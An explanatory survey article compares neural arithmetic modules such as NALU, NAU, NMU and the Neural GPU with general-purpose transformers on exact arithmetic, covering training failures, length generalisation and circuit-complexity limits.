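# Neural-Symbolic Hybrids and General-Purpose Transformers on Arithmetic and Symbolic Computation

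## What is being compared, and what counts as success?

A neural network is a program whose output depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the network does well on examples. Arithmetic, algebra and formal proof follow exact rules, and one wrong digit or sign makes the result wrong. Researchers have taken two broad approaches to getting networks to do this work. Some build neural-symbolic hybrids, which use both a learned network and explicit symbols or rules to produce the answer. Others train a general-purpose transformer, a standard network with no part designed for mathematics, usually on a very large body of text, and let it learn the rules or call an outside program that implements them.

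The systems being compared calculate 47 × 86 in different ways. A calculator program stores a procedure, for instance 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 80 = 3760, then 282 + 3760 = 4042, and runs it the same way every time. A network with built-in multiplication receives 47 and 86 as quantities. In one common design, it raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results, so training only has to find the powers. The output is 4042 if both powers are exactly 1, but about 3889 if the power on 47 is 0.99. A plain transformer receives the problem as text and has to produce "4042" as text, normally from left to right. Even the first digit requires calculation, since 46 × 86 is 3956, which starts with a 3. The transformer may write out partial products before it answers. A transformer with a calculator writes a request such as "47*86", an outside program calculates the product, and the transformer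 copies the result into its reply.

All of these systems can print 4042, but the reasons to trust the answer differ. The calculator's answer depends on the procedure its programmer wrote. The answer from the network with a built-in operation depends on that operation, chosen by the designer, and on the exponents learned in training. The plain transformer's answer depends only on its learned weights. When the transformer has a calculator, the multiplication is reliable, but the transformer can still send the wrong expression, such as "47*68" instead of "47*86".

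### How a transformer works

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Number Cookbook*, a benchmark of school-level numerical tasks, that a language model processes a number as a sequence of digits rather than as one quantity.

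Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. For each position i, it compares the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j that i can attend to, then averages the values with weights proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. This lets the model use the digits of both factors when it produces a digit of the product. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

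A transformer has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical limits, explains that this caps the number of sequential steps in a single pass. Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer, loosens the cap because each written token becomes input to another pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that without written steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T written steps, and vectors that grow slowly with the input, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can solve. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but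 only experiments can settle whether training finds them.

At each position in a training text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Pretraining does this on broad text, usually trillions of tokens for large language models (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material, such as worked sums or pairs of functions and their integrals. Developers also train models further to reason step by step in text. Next-token prediction has no explicit arithmetic objective, so "4042" becomes the likely continuation of "47 × 86 =" only to the extent that the weights capture multiplication, or at least this instance of it.

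### The arrangements

Some designers build operations into the network with an arithmetic module, a small layer whose weights are meant to settle on exact operations such as adding or multiplying its inputs. This gives the network an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that does not come from the data. Griffiths and colleagues use an example to show why every learner needs one. Given that "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, while another may guess "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses the same pattern of characters, and both guesses are consistent with the example. A module for addition or multiplication rules out most such alternatives in advance.

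Other systems make logical rules trainable. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, so training can't adjust its truth value gradually. These systems instead use truth values between 0 and 1 and replace connectives such as "and" with smooth formulas. If "and" becomes multiplication, premises with values of 0.9 and 0.8 give a conclusion with a value of 0.72, which training can raise or lower by changing the weights that produce either premise's value.

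A third arrangement keeps the network and the rules apart. A symbolic engine, such as a computer algebra system or a deduction program, manipulates formulas or facts by exact rules. The network may suggest which step the engine should try, or it may write a whole answer, which the engine or a proof checker such as Lean then accepts or rejects.

*Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025) calls systems with symbols inside the network "injective" and systems that join two independent parts "federative". Lappin reports that adding grammatical structure to language networks mostly raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. He also reports that federative systems did better, though he calls his preference for them a conjecture. His cases come mainly from language, images and optimisation, so they provide little evidence about arithmetic or proof.

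The remaining arrangement is a general transformer working alone or with tools. Researchers disagree over whether a tool call makes the system a hybrid. Lappin counts a language model that passes a problem to an optimisation solver as a hybrid, while *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet, 2026) treats plain tool use as a neighbouring topic.

### Tests of success

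The strictest common score is exact match, which counts an answer only if every digit or symbol is right. Softer scores, such as the share of digits that match, can mislead. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that produced 425.925535321 when the correct answer was 31415.92653582. Eight of the thirteen digits match, for a digit score of 0.62, but the answer is about 74 times too small. They also report the error in length, which here is two missing digits before the decimal point and one extra digit after it. In algebra, one integral can have many correct written forms, so a fair exact-match scorer has to test whether two expressions are equal instead of comparing them symbol by symbol.

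Extrapolation means giving right answers on inputs outside the range seen in training. A network that multiplies well up to 1,000 may have learned multiplication, or only a good approximation to it on that range, and testing it on larger numbers shows which. Length generalisation is extrapolation to longer inputs, for example from 5-digit to 50-digit numbers. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, add integers directly, with no tools or written steps, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% on the shortest numbers to about 15% on the longest. This was not a clean test of length generalisation, because outsiders do not know which lengths the training data contained.

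A high score does not guarantee correct answers on all inputs. Yuan and colleagues distinguish the average error of a model f̂ on a function f, which is the expected value of |f(x) − f̂(x)| over inputs like those in training, from the worst-case error, which is the largest value of |f(x) − f̂(x)| over every possible input. The average error can be tiny even when the worst-case error is huge. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but adding 1 more causes carries that change every digit and lengthen the answer. Yuan and colleagues expect a transformer's errors to be rare but large, and concentrated at such boundaries.

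Testing a sample of problems cannot guarantee that a system is always correct. *Number Cookbook* uses 1,000 questions for each task and length. A perfect score on 1,000 random questions is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing every case is infeasible, since there are roughly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. A guarantee therefore needs either a proof about the procedure or a check on each answer, and a check covers only the answers it accepts. A system whose checker rejected every answer would never give a wrong one, so the share of problems solved must be reported along with the guarantee.

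Doing well on these tests can conflict with handling a wide range of problems and with keeping computation low. A calculator is exact but cannot start on a problem that Yang and colleagues quote from a school-level test set: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell in all? A person or another system first has to turn the story into 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. Transformers do that part well, but they need more computation than a calculator. Of the two usual aids, written steps take extra time and use up space in the model's input, and calls to outside tools slow the reply.

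### Why small error rates matter

Small error rates matter more in long calculations. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no later step repairs a mistake, then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. For p = 0.99 and t = 100, that is about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that a system can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. For s = 0.5, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps tenfold, from about 69 to 693, even though the gain looks negligible on a short test.

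Real models break the formula's assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on each individual turn also declined, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and one version of GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

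Splitting the work helps further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free run of a million steps in which language-model agents handled the smallest possible steps one at a time. Under the simple formula, a 50% chance of such a run requires an error rate below one in 1.4 million steps. *LEAD* (2026) still found that accuracy fell quickly over long chains of easy steps, and attributed reliable execution more to isolating each step than to shortening the inputs.

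### Where the disagreement began

The dispute predates transformers and began as a debate about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) contrasted "Classical" models with connectionist ones, the neural networks of the day. A Classical model builds complex symbols from parts and operates on symbols according to their form. For example, one rule takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and yields P, whatever P and Q are. In a network, as they describe it, one node stands for "A and B" and another for "A". Activity in the first node causes activity in the second, but neither node is part of the other.

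Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought needs Classical structure, in which complex representations are built from simpler parts. Knowledge of addition applies to an unlimited number of sums. A machine with a separate memory can handle longer sums if it gets more memory, whereas adding units to a network changes the machine itself. Their main argument, which does not depend on unlimited capacity, is that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity and explain it by the parts that such thoughts share. A network could still be the hardware on which a symbol system runs, but it would then be the symbols that explain thought.

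Connectionists rejected the choice they were offered. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that a network's variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument against connectionism, as stated, would also rule out networks that implement Classical machines, which everyone agrees are possible. In his view, the mistake was to tie each concept to a fixed place. A pattern spread over many units can vary with a concept's role, so the pattern for "John" can differ depending on whether John is the lover or the loved.

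Other connectionists questioned how systematic people are. The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* restates a position from connectionism's founding books of 1986, that people are good at patterns and poor at logic, so they write symbols down and work through them in easy steps. On this view, equations and programs are tools that a network-like mind learns to use and partly internalises.

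Sutton (2019) makes an engineering argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, he argues that general methods which exploit growing computation are eventually the most effective, by a wide margin. Researchers build in what they know, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and a method based on search or learning at larger scale overtakes them. He cites chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, as well as Go two decades later, speech recognition and computer vision. Even while built-in knowledge helps, it takes up researchers' time and complicates the system in ways that make added computation harder to use. He wants designers to build in only the methods a system needs to find such knowledge itself. Those methods include search as well as learning, so he objects to hand-written domain knowledge, not to exact computation as such.

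## Can a network be built to calculate exactly?

Sutton objects that hand-written knowledge tends to lose to learners with more computation. The rules of arithmetic are short, complete and certainly right, so they are safer to build in than a chess player's judgement. Designers have built them in at two levels. An arithmetic module receives numbers as quantities and has addition or multiplication in its formula, so training only has to select the inputs and sometimes the operation. Other networks receive strings of digits and have to learn a procedure such as long addition.

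### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

An ordinary small network has trouble even copying a number. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to output whatever number they received, using values between −5 and 5, and then tested them on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Networks whose hidden layers used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1, did barely better than a network that always answers 0. Once the hidden values reach the flat ends of the curve, the network's output stops growing with the input. Networks without such a function copied large numbers almost perfectly, but they can only compute weighted sums, so they cannot multiply.

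The module that Trask and colleagues proposed, the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), keeps each number as a single value. It combines the values with weights that should settle on −1, 0 or 1. Each weight W comes from two trainable numbers, Ŵ and M̂:

W = tanh(Ŵ) · sigmoid(M̂)

The sigmoid is another S-shaped function, with values between 0 and 1. W is close to 1 when Ŵ and M̂ are both large and positive, close to −1 when Ŵ is large and negative and M̂ is large and positive, and close to 0 when M̂ is large and negative, whatever Ŵ is. Both curves are flat at these extremes, so a weight that gets there tends to stay. Values in between remain possible because training moves weights in small steps and has to pass through them.

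The additive path is a weighted sum, a = Σ Wᵢxᵢ. For the inputs x = (3, 5, 7), the weights (1, 0, 1) give 3 + 7 = 10, and the weights (1, −1, 0) give 3 − 5 = −2. The multiplicative path applies the same weights to logarithms, since adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product:

m = exp(Σ Wᵢ ln(|xᵢ| + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm defined when an input is 0. With W = (1, 0, 1), the sum is ln 3 + ln 7 = ln 21, and the exponential turns it back into 21. A weight of −1 divides by its input, and a weight of 0.5 multiplies by its input's square root.

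A gate then mixes the two results. Its value is g = sigmoid(Σ Gᵢxᵢ), where the Gᵢ are further trainable weights. The output is y = g·a + (1 − g)·m. If g is 1, the output is the sum, 10, and if g is 0, it is the product, 21. If g is stuck at 0.5, the output is 15.5, which is neither. The designers supplied the list of operations and the preference for whole-number weights. The network has to learn which inputs to use and whether to add or multiply them.

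In the main test, the network received 100 numbers and had to find two stretches of the list, add up each one, and combine the two totals. It learned only from the final answers. Trask and colleagues then tested it on values larger than any in training and measured its error as a percentage of an untrained network's error. Two stacked NALUs had an error of 0.0% on addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares and square roots, and 0.7% on division. A conventional network had an error of 42.6% on addition and 10.1% on multiplication.

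In another version, the network received the numbers over time, in 10 steps during training and 1,000 in the test. Division failed in this version, with an error about ten times an untrained network's or worse. Errors were also scored relative to an untrained network's, which hid some of them. On multiplication, a mean squared error (the average squared difference from the right answer) of 47 counted as 0.0 because the untrained network's was about 337,000.

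### Why training often failed

A good score from one trained network doesn't show how often training finds the operation. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, set a stricter criterion. They shifted the correct weights by 0.00001 and measured the error on numbers outside the training range. A trained network succeeded only if its error was smaller. They ran 4,800 experiments with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the random training examples.

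In 100 runs per operation, the NALU succeeded 14 times at addition, 14 times at subtraction, and never at multiplication or division. The additive path on its own succeeded in every addition and subtraction run. The multiplicative path, with an additive layer in front of it, succeeded in 31% of its multiplication runs and none of its division runs.

The gate caused much of the damage. In *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020), Madsen and Johansen report that both paths improve early in training, and then the gate settles on one almost at random. If it settles on the wrong one, the right path no longer affects the output, so training gets no signal that could bring it back. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) describes another flaw, which the designers of a later module had identified. The gate depends on the inputs, and sigmoid(−z) equals 1 − sigmoid(z).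 A gate close to 1 for the inputs (2, 2) is therefore close to 0 for (−2, −2), so the unit adds one pair and multiplies the other.

The remaining problems come from the logarithm, which needs a positive input. The formula therefore takes the absolute value, so −3 × 7 comes out as 21. Division is worse because a weight of −1 turns an input of 0.001 into a factor of about 1,000. Even slightly negative weights can make the output extremely large when inputs are near 0, so allowing division makes multiplication harder to learn.

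### Separate units for addition and multiplication

Madsen and Johansen replaced the two paths with separate units and dropped division. In their Neural Addition Unit (NAU), each weight is a plain trainable number, clipped during training to the range from −1 to 1. A penalty of min(|W|, 1 − |W|), which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, pushes each weight towards the nearest of those values. The penalty starts late in training so that the weights can first move towards a solution.

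The Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) has weights between 0 and 1 and uses no logarithms:

z = ∏(Wᵢxᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ)

A weight of 1 makes the factor equal to xᵢ, and a weight of 0 makes it 1, which doesn't change the product. For x = (3, 5, 7) and W = (1, 0, 1), the factors are 3, 1 and 7, and the output is 21. Negative inputs keep their sign.

Weights that are only nearly right give wrong answers. If the first weight is 0.9, its factor is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 = 2.8 and the output is 19.6, which is 1.4 too low. With 300 and 700 in place of 3 and 7, the output is 270.1 × 700 = 189,070 instead of 210,000. The error can be larger when an input that should have no effect gets a small weight. With W = (1, 0.1, 1), the factor for the 5 is 1.4 and the output rises to 29.4. If the 5 becomes 500, the factor is 50.9 and the output is 1,068.9, although the right answer is still 21.

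The NMU met the strict criterion in 98% of multiplication runs, but its designers had to choose the operation and the order of the layers because a gate between an NAU and an NMU also behaved almost at random. Every multiplication model tested failed when all the training inputs lay between 1.1 and 1.2, probably because nearly identical inputs give little evidence of which ones belong in each total.

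Those tests combined several difficulties, so Mistry and colleagues built a simpler benchmark in which a single module receives two numbers and must learn one operation. They trained each module with 25 seeds on each of nine input ranges, some of them negative or very close to zero, and tested it on numbers further from zero. The iNALU is a NALU that restores signs and has a gate that does not depend on the input. The RealNPU, a simplified Neural Power Unit, has only a multiplicative path. It keeps the logarithm and adds a sign correction and a gate that screens out irrelevant inputs. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) later tested a new module, the DMU, on the same benchmark. The table gives the number of ranges, out of nine, on which all 25 runs succeeded.

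| Module | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| iNALU | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| NAU | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| NMU | – | – | 7 | – |
| RealNPU | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| DMU | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The NAU's perfect record depended on having only two inputs. When Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs, its addition failed on two of the ranges. The DMU's record depended on a stronger assumption, because Curry fixed in advance which inputs to use and their signs. Training adjusted only a gate between addition and multiplication, or between subtraction and division. When training also had to find the signs, the DMU succeeded much less often.

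### Learning a procedure over digits

An arithmetic module's weights select an operation and the computer's processor performs it, so even a perfect module does not learn to carry. Because the processor normally stores numbers to about 7 or 16 significant digits, multiplying two 20-digit numbers exactly requires a procedure that works on the digits themselves.

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which places the binary digits of both numbers in a line of cells, each holding a set of values. One small set of weights updates every cell from its neighbours. The network repeats this update as many times as the input has symbols, so longer numbers get more steps. The loop and the restriction to neighbouring cells are built into the network. It was trained on problems and their answers, without worked steps, using numbers of up to 20 bits.

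The best models made no errors on additions and multiplications of up to 2,000 bits. But Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 models for each result, with various settings and seeds, and usually only a few handled 2,000 bits. They also had to train each model on shorter numbers until it did well before moving on to longer ones, and to start with several sets of weights for different steps, which they gradually merged into one. With decimal digits, the network never learned long multiplication.

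Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, got decimal multiplication to work by using larger models and training them first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. They also found that the models had a serious weakness on long carries. These almost never appear in random test problems, because the chance that a carry runs through a given number of decimal digits falls by a factor of ten with each extra digit. They trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 different seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before the model failed half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models and 33 or more for about 5%, with a maximum of 112. Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem, since models trained on carries of 20 digits usually still failed at 30.

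Multiplication had similar gaps. A model that was over 99% accurate on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One model got 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded with zeros this way. Averaging several models would remove these errors, because models trained from different random seeds fail on different pairs, but all the models failed on long carries.

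Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made training much less dependent on luck. All their trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, and they learned decimal multiplication with each digit written in binary. An error rate below 1% is still not exactness, and it allows rare failures like those Price and colleagues found.

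### Learning from worked traces

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained their network on the intermediate steps of each calculation as well as the answers. The network, a differentiable finite-state transducer, moves around a grid. At each step it reads one symbol xₜ, which selects a matrix A(xₜ), and updates its internal state by hₜ₊₁ = A(xₜ)hₜ. Two more matrices, also selected by the symbol, turn the state into scores for what to write and where to move. A program carries out the highest-scoring choices, and the cycle repeats.

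The training data are recordings of an expert program that the researchers wrote by hand. Each recording lists the symbols the expert read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal state, so the network has to learn to remember a carry. The researchers gave the network's state exactly as many dimensions as the expert had states, though, which was 20 for decimal addition.

For decimal addition, the researchers trained the network on 225 examples with numbers of at most 3 digits. These included all 100 pairs of single digits and all 100 pairs of repeated-digit numbers, such as 777 + 444. The trained network made no errors in any test up to 2,450 digits, where one sum takes about 12 million moves and fills the graphics processor's memory. The tests at that length included the 100 repeated-digit pairs, which the researchers had found to be the hard cases, and a few random pairs. For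 decimal multiplication, a network trained on 10,000 examples with numbers of up to 5 digits made no errors in tests up to 180 digits, again the most that memory allowed.

Papazov and colleagues point out that no general algorithm can decide whether two such agents always behave alike, so they rely on tests. That does not rule out a proof about one particular trained network, but they do not give one. Their comparison with the Neural GPU also varies both the architecture and the training data, because they trained their own network on traces and compared it with published results for a Neural GPU trained on answers alone. The traces may account for as much of the advantage as the architecture does.

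### A grid that holds the partial products

An even smaller network can multiply if a program does the first part of the work. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), Wei uses ordinary code to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other and store the products in a grid, with the product of bit i and bit j in row i, column j. The network finishes the long multiplication by sliding these partial products diagonally into the first column and passing carries down it.

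In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, and all four partial products are 1. The first column, with the lowest bit first, starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. One step adds the products from the second column, giving 1, 2, 1, 0. The 2 then becomes a 0 and a carry, giving 1, 0, 2, 0, and the next carry gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 1 + 8 = 9. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on the cells next to it.

Wei trained a 321-parameter cellular automaton, a network that applies the same rule to every cell of a grid. The network receives each cell's value v and also cos(πv), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. This extra input makes carries easier to detect. A program rounds each cell to a whole number after every step, so small errors do not add up. Each training example paired a random intermediate grid, from a calculation on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, with the correct next grid. Hand-written code for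 the correct rule produced both grids, so the network learned to imitate a rule that its designer already had.

An outer loop then applied the learned rule until the grid stopped changing. The network generalised with all ten seeds, and Wei reports exact products for every number tested, up to 4,096 bits. The tests used only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths, so at 95% confidence the error rate there could still be nearly 6%. A better reason to expect the result to hold is that, under the correct rule, no cell ever exceeds 3, however long the numbers are. A longer multiplication therefore has more cells but few new combinations of neighbours.

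On the same grids and rule, Wei also trained three small transformers and Mamba, a model that processes a sequence in order while updating an internal state. All four predicted single training steps perfectly, but accuracy fell to 0% when the loop applied their predictions repeatedly to longer numbers. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention averaging over the whole grid, so that its weights change as the grid grows. Mamba reads the grid as one long line, which separates cells that were neighbours. These failures concern a local rule that a loop applies many times, and a transformer that has to multiply directly from text faces other obstacles too.

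Wei argues more broadly that multiplication is difficult because of how the numbers are laid out. Researchers often blame long-range dependency, meaning that the highest digit of a product can depend on the lowest digits of both factors through a chain of carries. In Wei's account, this difficulty appears when a model receives the numbers as a line of text and vanishes on the grid, where the rule is simpler and works on far longer numbers. The lowest bits still affect the highest one after many steps, but Wei does not count a signal that passes from cell to cell as long-range.

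The argument is weaker on how the grid is filled. The program has to pair every bit of one factor with every bit of the other, including bits from opposite ends of the input. Some of this long-range work is done when the data is prepared, so the network does not have to learn it. Layout still matters a great deal, and the best one depends on the task. When Price and colleagues lined up the two numbers one above the other, the Neural GPU learned addition more easily but multiplication less easily.

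### How much credit the architecture deserves

Architecture made a clear difference in Wei's experiment, since the cellular automaton succeeded with the same grids that the transformers and Mamba failed on. Two features probably explain much of the success over long calculations. The networks that work on digits take more steps for longer inputs, and the newer ones turn their results back into definite symbols or whole numbers after every step.

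But reliability also rose with how much of the procedure the designers supplied. The Neural GPU had to learn the whole procedure from answers, and very few seeds led to models that could handle long carries. The transducer learned from every move of an expert. The cellular automaton had to learn only one local rule, from correct examples of that rule, after a program had formed the partial products. Curry's module followed the same pattern with quantities, and was no longer perfect when more of the procedure was left to training. These results show that gradient training can recover a compact exact procedure if the designers narrow the search enough. They are much weaker evidence that it would find an algorithm nobody had written down.

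### Inside larger systems

A module that selects one operation between two given numbers is of little use by itself, because a calculator already does that. It could be more useful inside a larger network that has to work out the numbers first. Trask and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, to set the weights of a NALU as it read short programs with additions, subtractions and conditions. After training on two-digit numbers, the combined network still worked on three- and four-digit numbers, where the standard networks failed.

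A game-playing agent gained less. It had to reach a square at a stated time, and training used times from 5 to 12. With the additive part of a NALU added as a module, the agent performed well for times up to 19, while the ordinary agent got worse after 13. For times above 20, the agent with the module never reached the square.

Joint training can also produce correct answers from misread inputs. Madsen and Johansen connected an NMU to a network that read images of handwritten digits, and trained the pair to multiply two digits. The image network could learn to report a 9 as 81 while the NMU used a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. After they added a penalty against such solutions, the system could multiply much longer sequences, in tests of up to 20 digits.

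Mistry and colleagues list uses of the NALU in predicting vehicle paths, counting cells in microscope images and estimating how long programs take to run. Several of these systems handled values outside the training range better, but the NALU did not extrapolate when predicting infrared radiation from other wavelengths in an astronomical task. These tasks call for good estimates rather than exact answers, and nobody examined what the modules in the cell-counting work had learned.

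There is even less evidence for networks that work on digits. In the experiments on the Neural GPU, the transducer and the cellular automaton, a program put the arithmetic problems into the required form beforehand, and no larger system chose the problems or used the results. Curry suggests placing arithmetic units inside language models but leaves the experiment to future work.

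## Can an ordinary transformer learn to add and multiply?

A general-purpose transformer has no multiplication unit and no built-in loop over digits, so it must learn from training whatever procedure it uses. How hard a procedure is to learn depends on how much of the calculation the model must finish before it writes each digit.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. In 47 × 86, that gives a₀ = 7, a₁ = 4, b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 8. Column k of the product collects the pairs of digits whose positions add up to k:

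sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, for all i + j = k

Adding the carry from the column to the right, rₖ₋₁, gives the column total. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry:

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps the remainder after division by 10, and the half-brackets round down.

| Column k | Products | sₖ | Carry in | Total | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
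| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom row up gives 4042. The rightmost digit depends on only one product. The leftmost digit depends on all the products, but a rough estimate often gives it. Here, 50 × 90 = 4500 also starts with 4. The middle digits depend on many products and require an exact total. When both factors have 4 digits, column 3 adds four products to a carry that depends on six more, and an error of 1 in the total makes the digit wrong.

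### A small transformer that failed, and two that succeeded

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where ordinary training goes wrong. They used transformers with only two layers and four attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel) in each layer. They trained the models from random weights on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers, with all digits written from right to left.

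A model trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The researchers then trained the same 2-layer design with implicit chain of thought, a method that Deng and colleagues had introduced. At first, each training example contained written working. For 12 × 34, the working is "48 + 360 (408)", where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30 and the number in brackets is the running total. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the front of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The finished model answered directly and got all 1,000 test products right.

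Two layers can therefore implement a working procedure for multiplying 4-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not produce one. Bai and colleagues tracked the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for each digit of the product. It dropped almost at once for the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later for the third digit from the right. For the four digits in between, the loss levelled off and stayed high, even though these digits now supplied nearly all of the signal for changing the weights. Training had reached a local optimum, a point where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

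To see what the successful model had learned, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the model's scores for each output digit. The effects matched the column formula. In the failed model, the middle output digits lacked some of the dependencies the formula requires. The researchers also tested whether the column total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, could be read from each model's internal vectors. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the total from those vectors, and its errors were much smaller on the successful model.

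That model works in two stages. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit from each factor, say a₁ and b₁, and stores a combination of the two at the current position in the text. In the second layer, the heads retrieve the partial products that a column needs from these earlier positions. For column 2, they retrieve a₂b₀, a₁b₁, and a₀b₂, along with the products from lower columns that determine the carry.

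Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by going back to ordinary training and adding a hint. They attached small linear read-outs to two heads in the second layer and trained them to predict the column total at every answer digit. Training then minimised a combined loss:

L = L_text + λ · L_sum

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_sum is the mean squared error of the predicted column totals, and λ sets the weight of L_sum. With this extra loss term, the 2-layer model reached 99% accuracy without writing out intermediate steps. It learned the outermost digits first and then worked inwards.

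The hint supplied the quantity that the failed model lacked, so its success is good evidence for the diagnosis. But the researchers had to know the algorithm to write the hint, and they acknowledge that it suits only this task. They therefore deserve part of the credit for the correct answers, as do the designers of the arithmetic modules.

The paper's title is also too sweeping for transformers in general. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 large models to multiply two 4-digit numbers with written reasoning switched off. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. They warn against reading the scores as a ranking, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. Still, some large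 pretrained transformers can clearly produce all eight digits without written steps.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theoretical results differ for addition and multiplication. Li and colleagues proved that, without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can compute only what constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can.

Such a circuit can add. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 2,995 + 8, the units add up to 13 and the next two columns to 9 each, so a carry reaches the thousands and the answer is 3,003. The circuit can check every column where the carry could start at once and combine the results with one OR, so longer numbers need more gates but not more layers.

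Whether a transformer of fixed depth can multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass depends on whether its numerical precision can grow with the input. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot decide whether a long list of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s unless the number of gates grows enormously. Multiplication is at least as hard for these circuits, because the factors can be chosen so that one binary digit of the product gives the answer. Gates that can count remove this obstacle. Attention can count by averaging, but the model must store the average precisely enough to distinguish 500 ones in 1,000 from 501.

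All of this concerns numbers that grow without limit, so it does not rule out 4-digit products, which a two-layer transformer computed in the experiment by Bai and colleagues.

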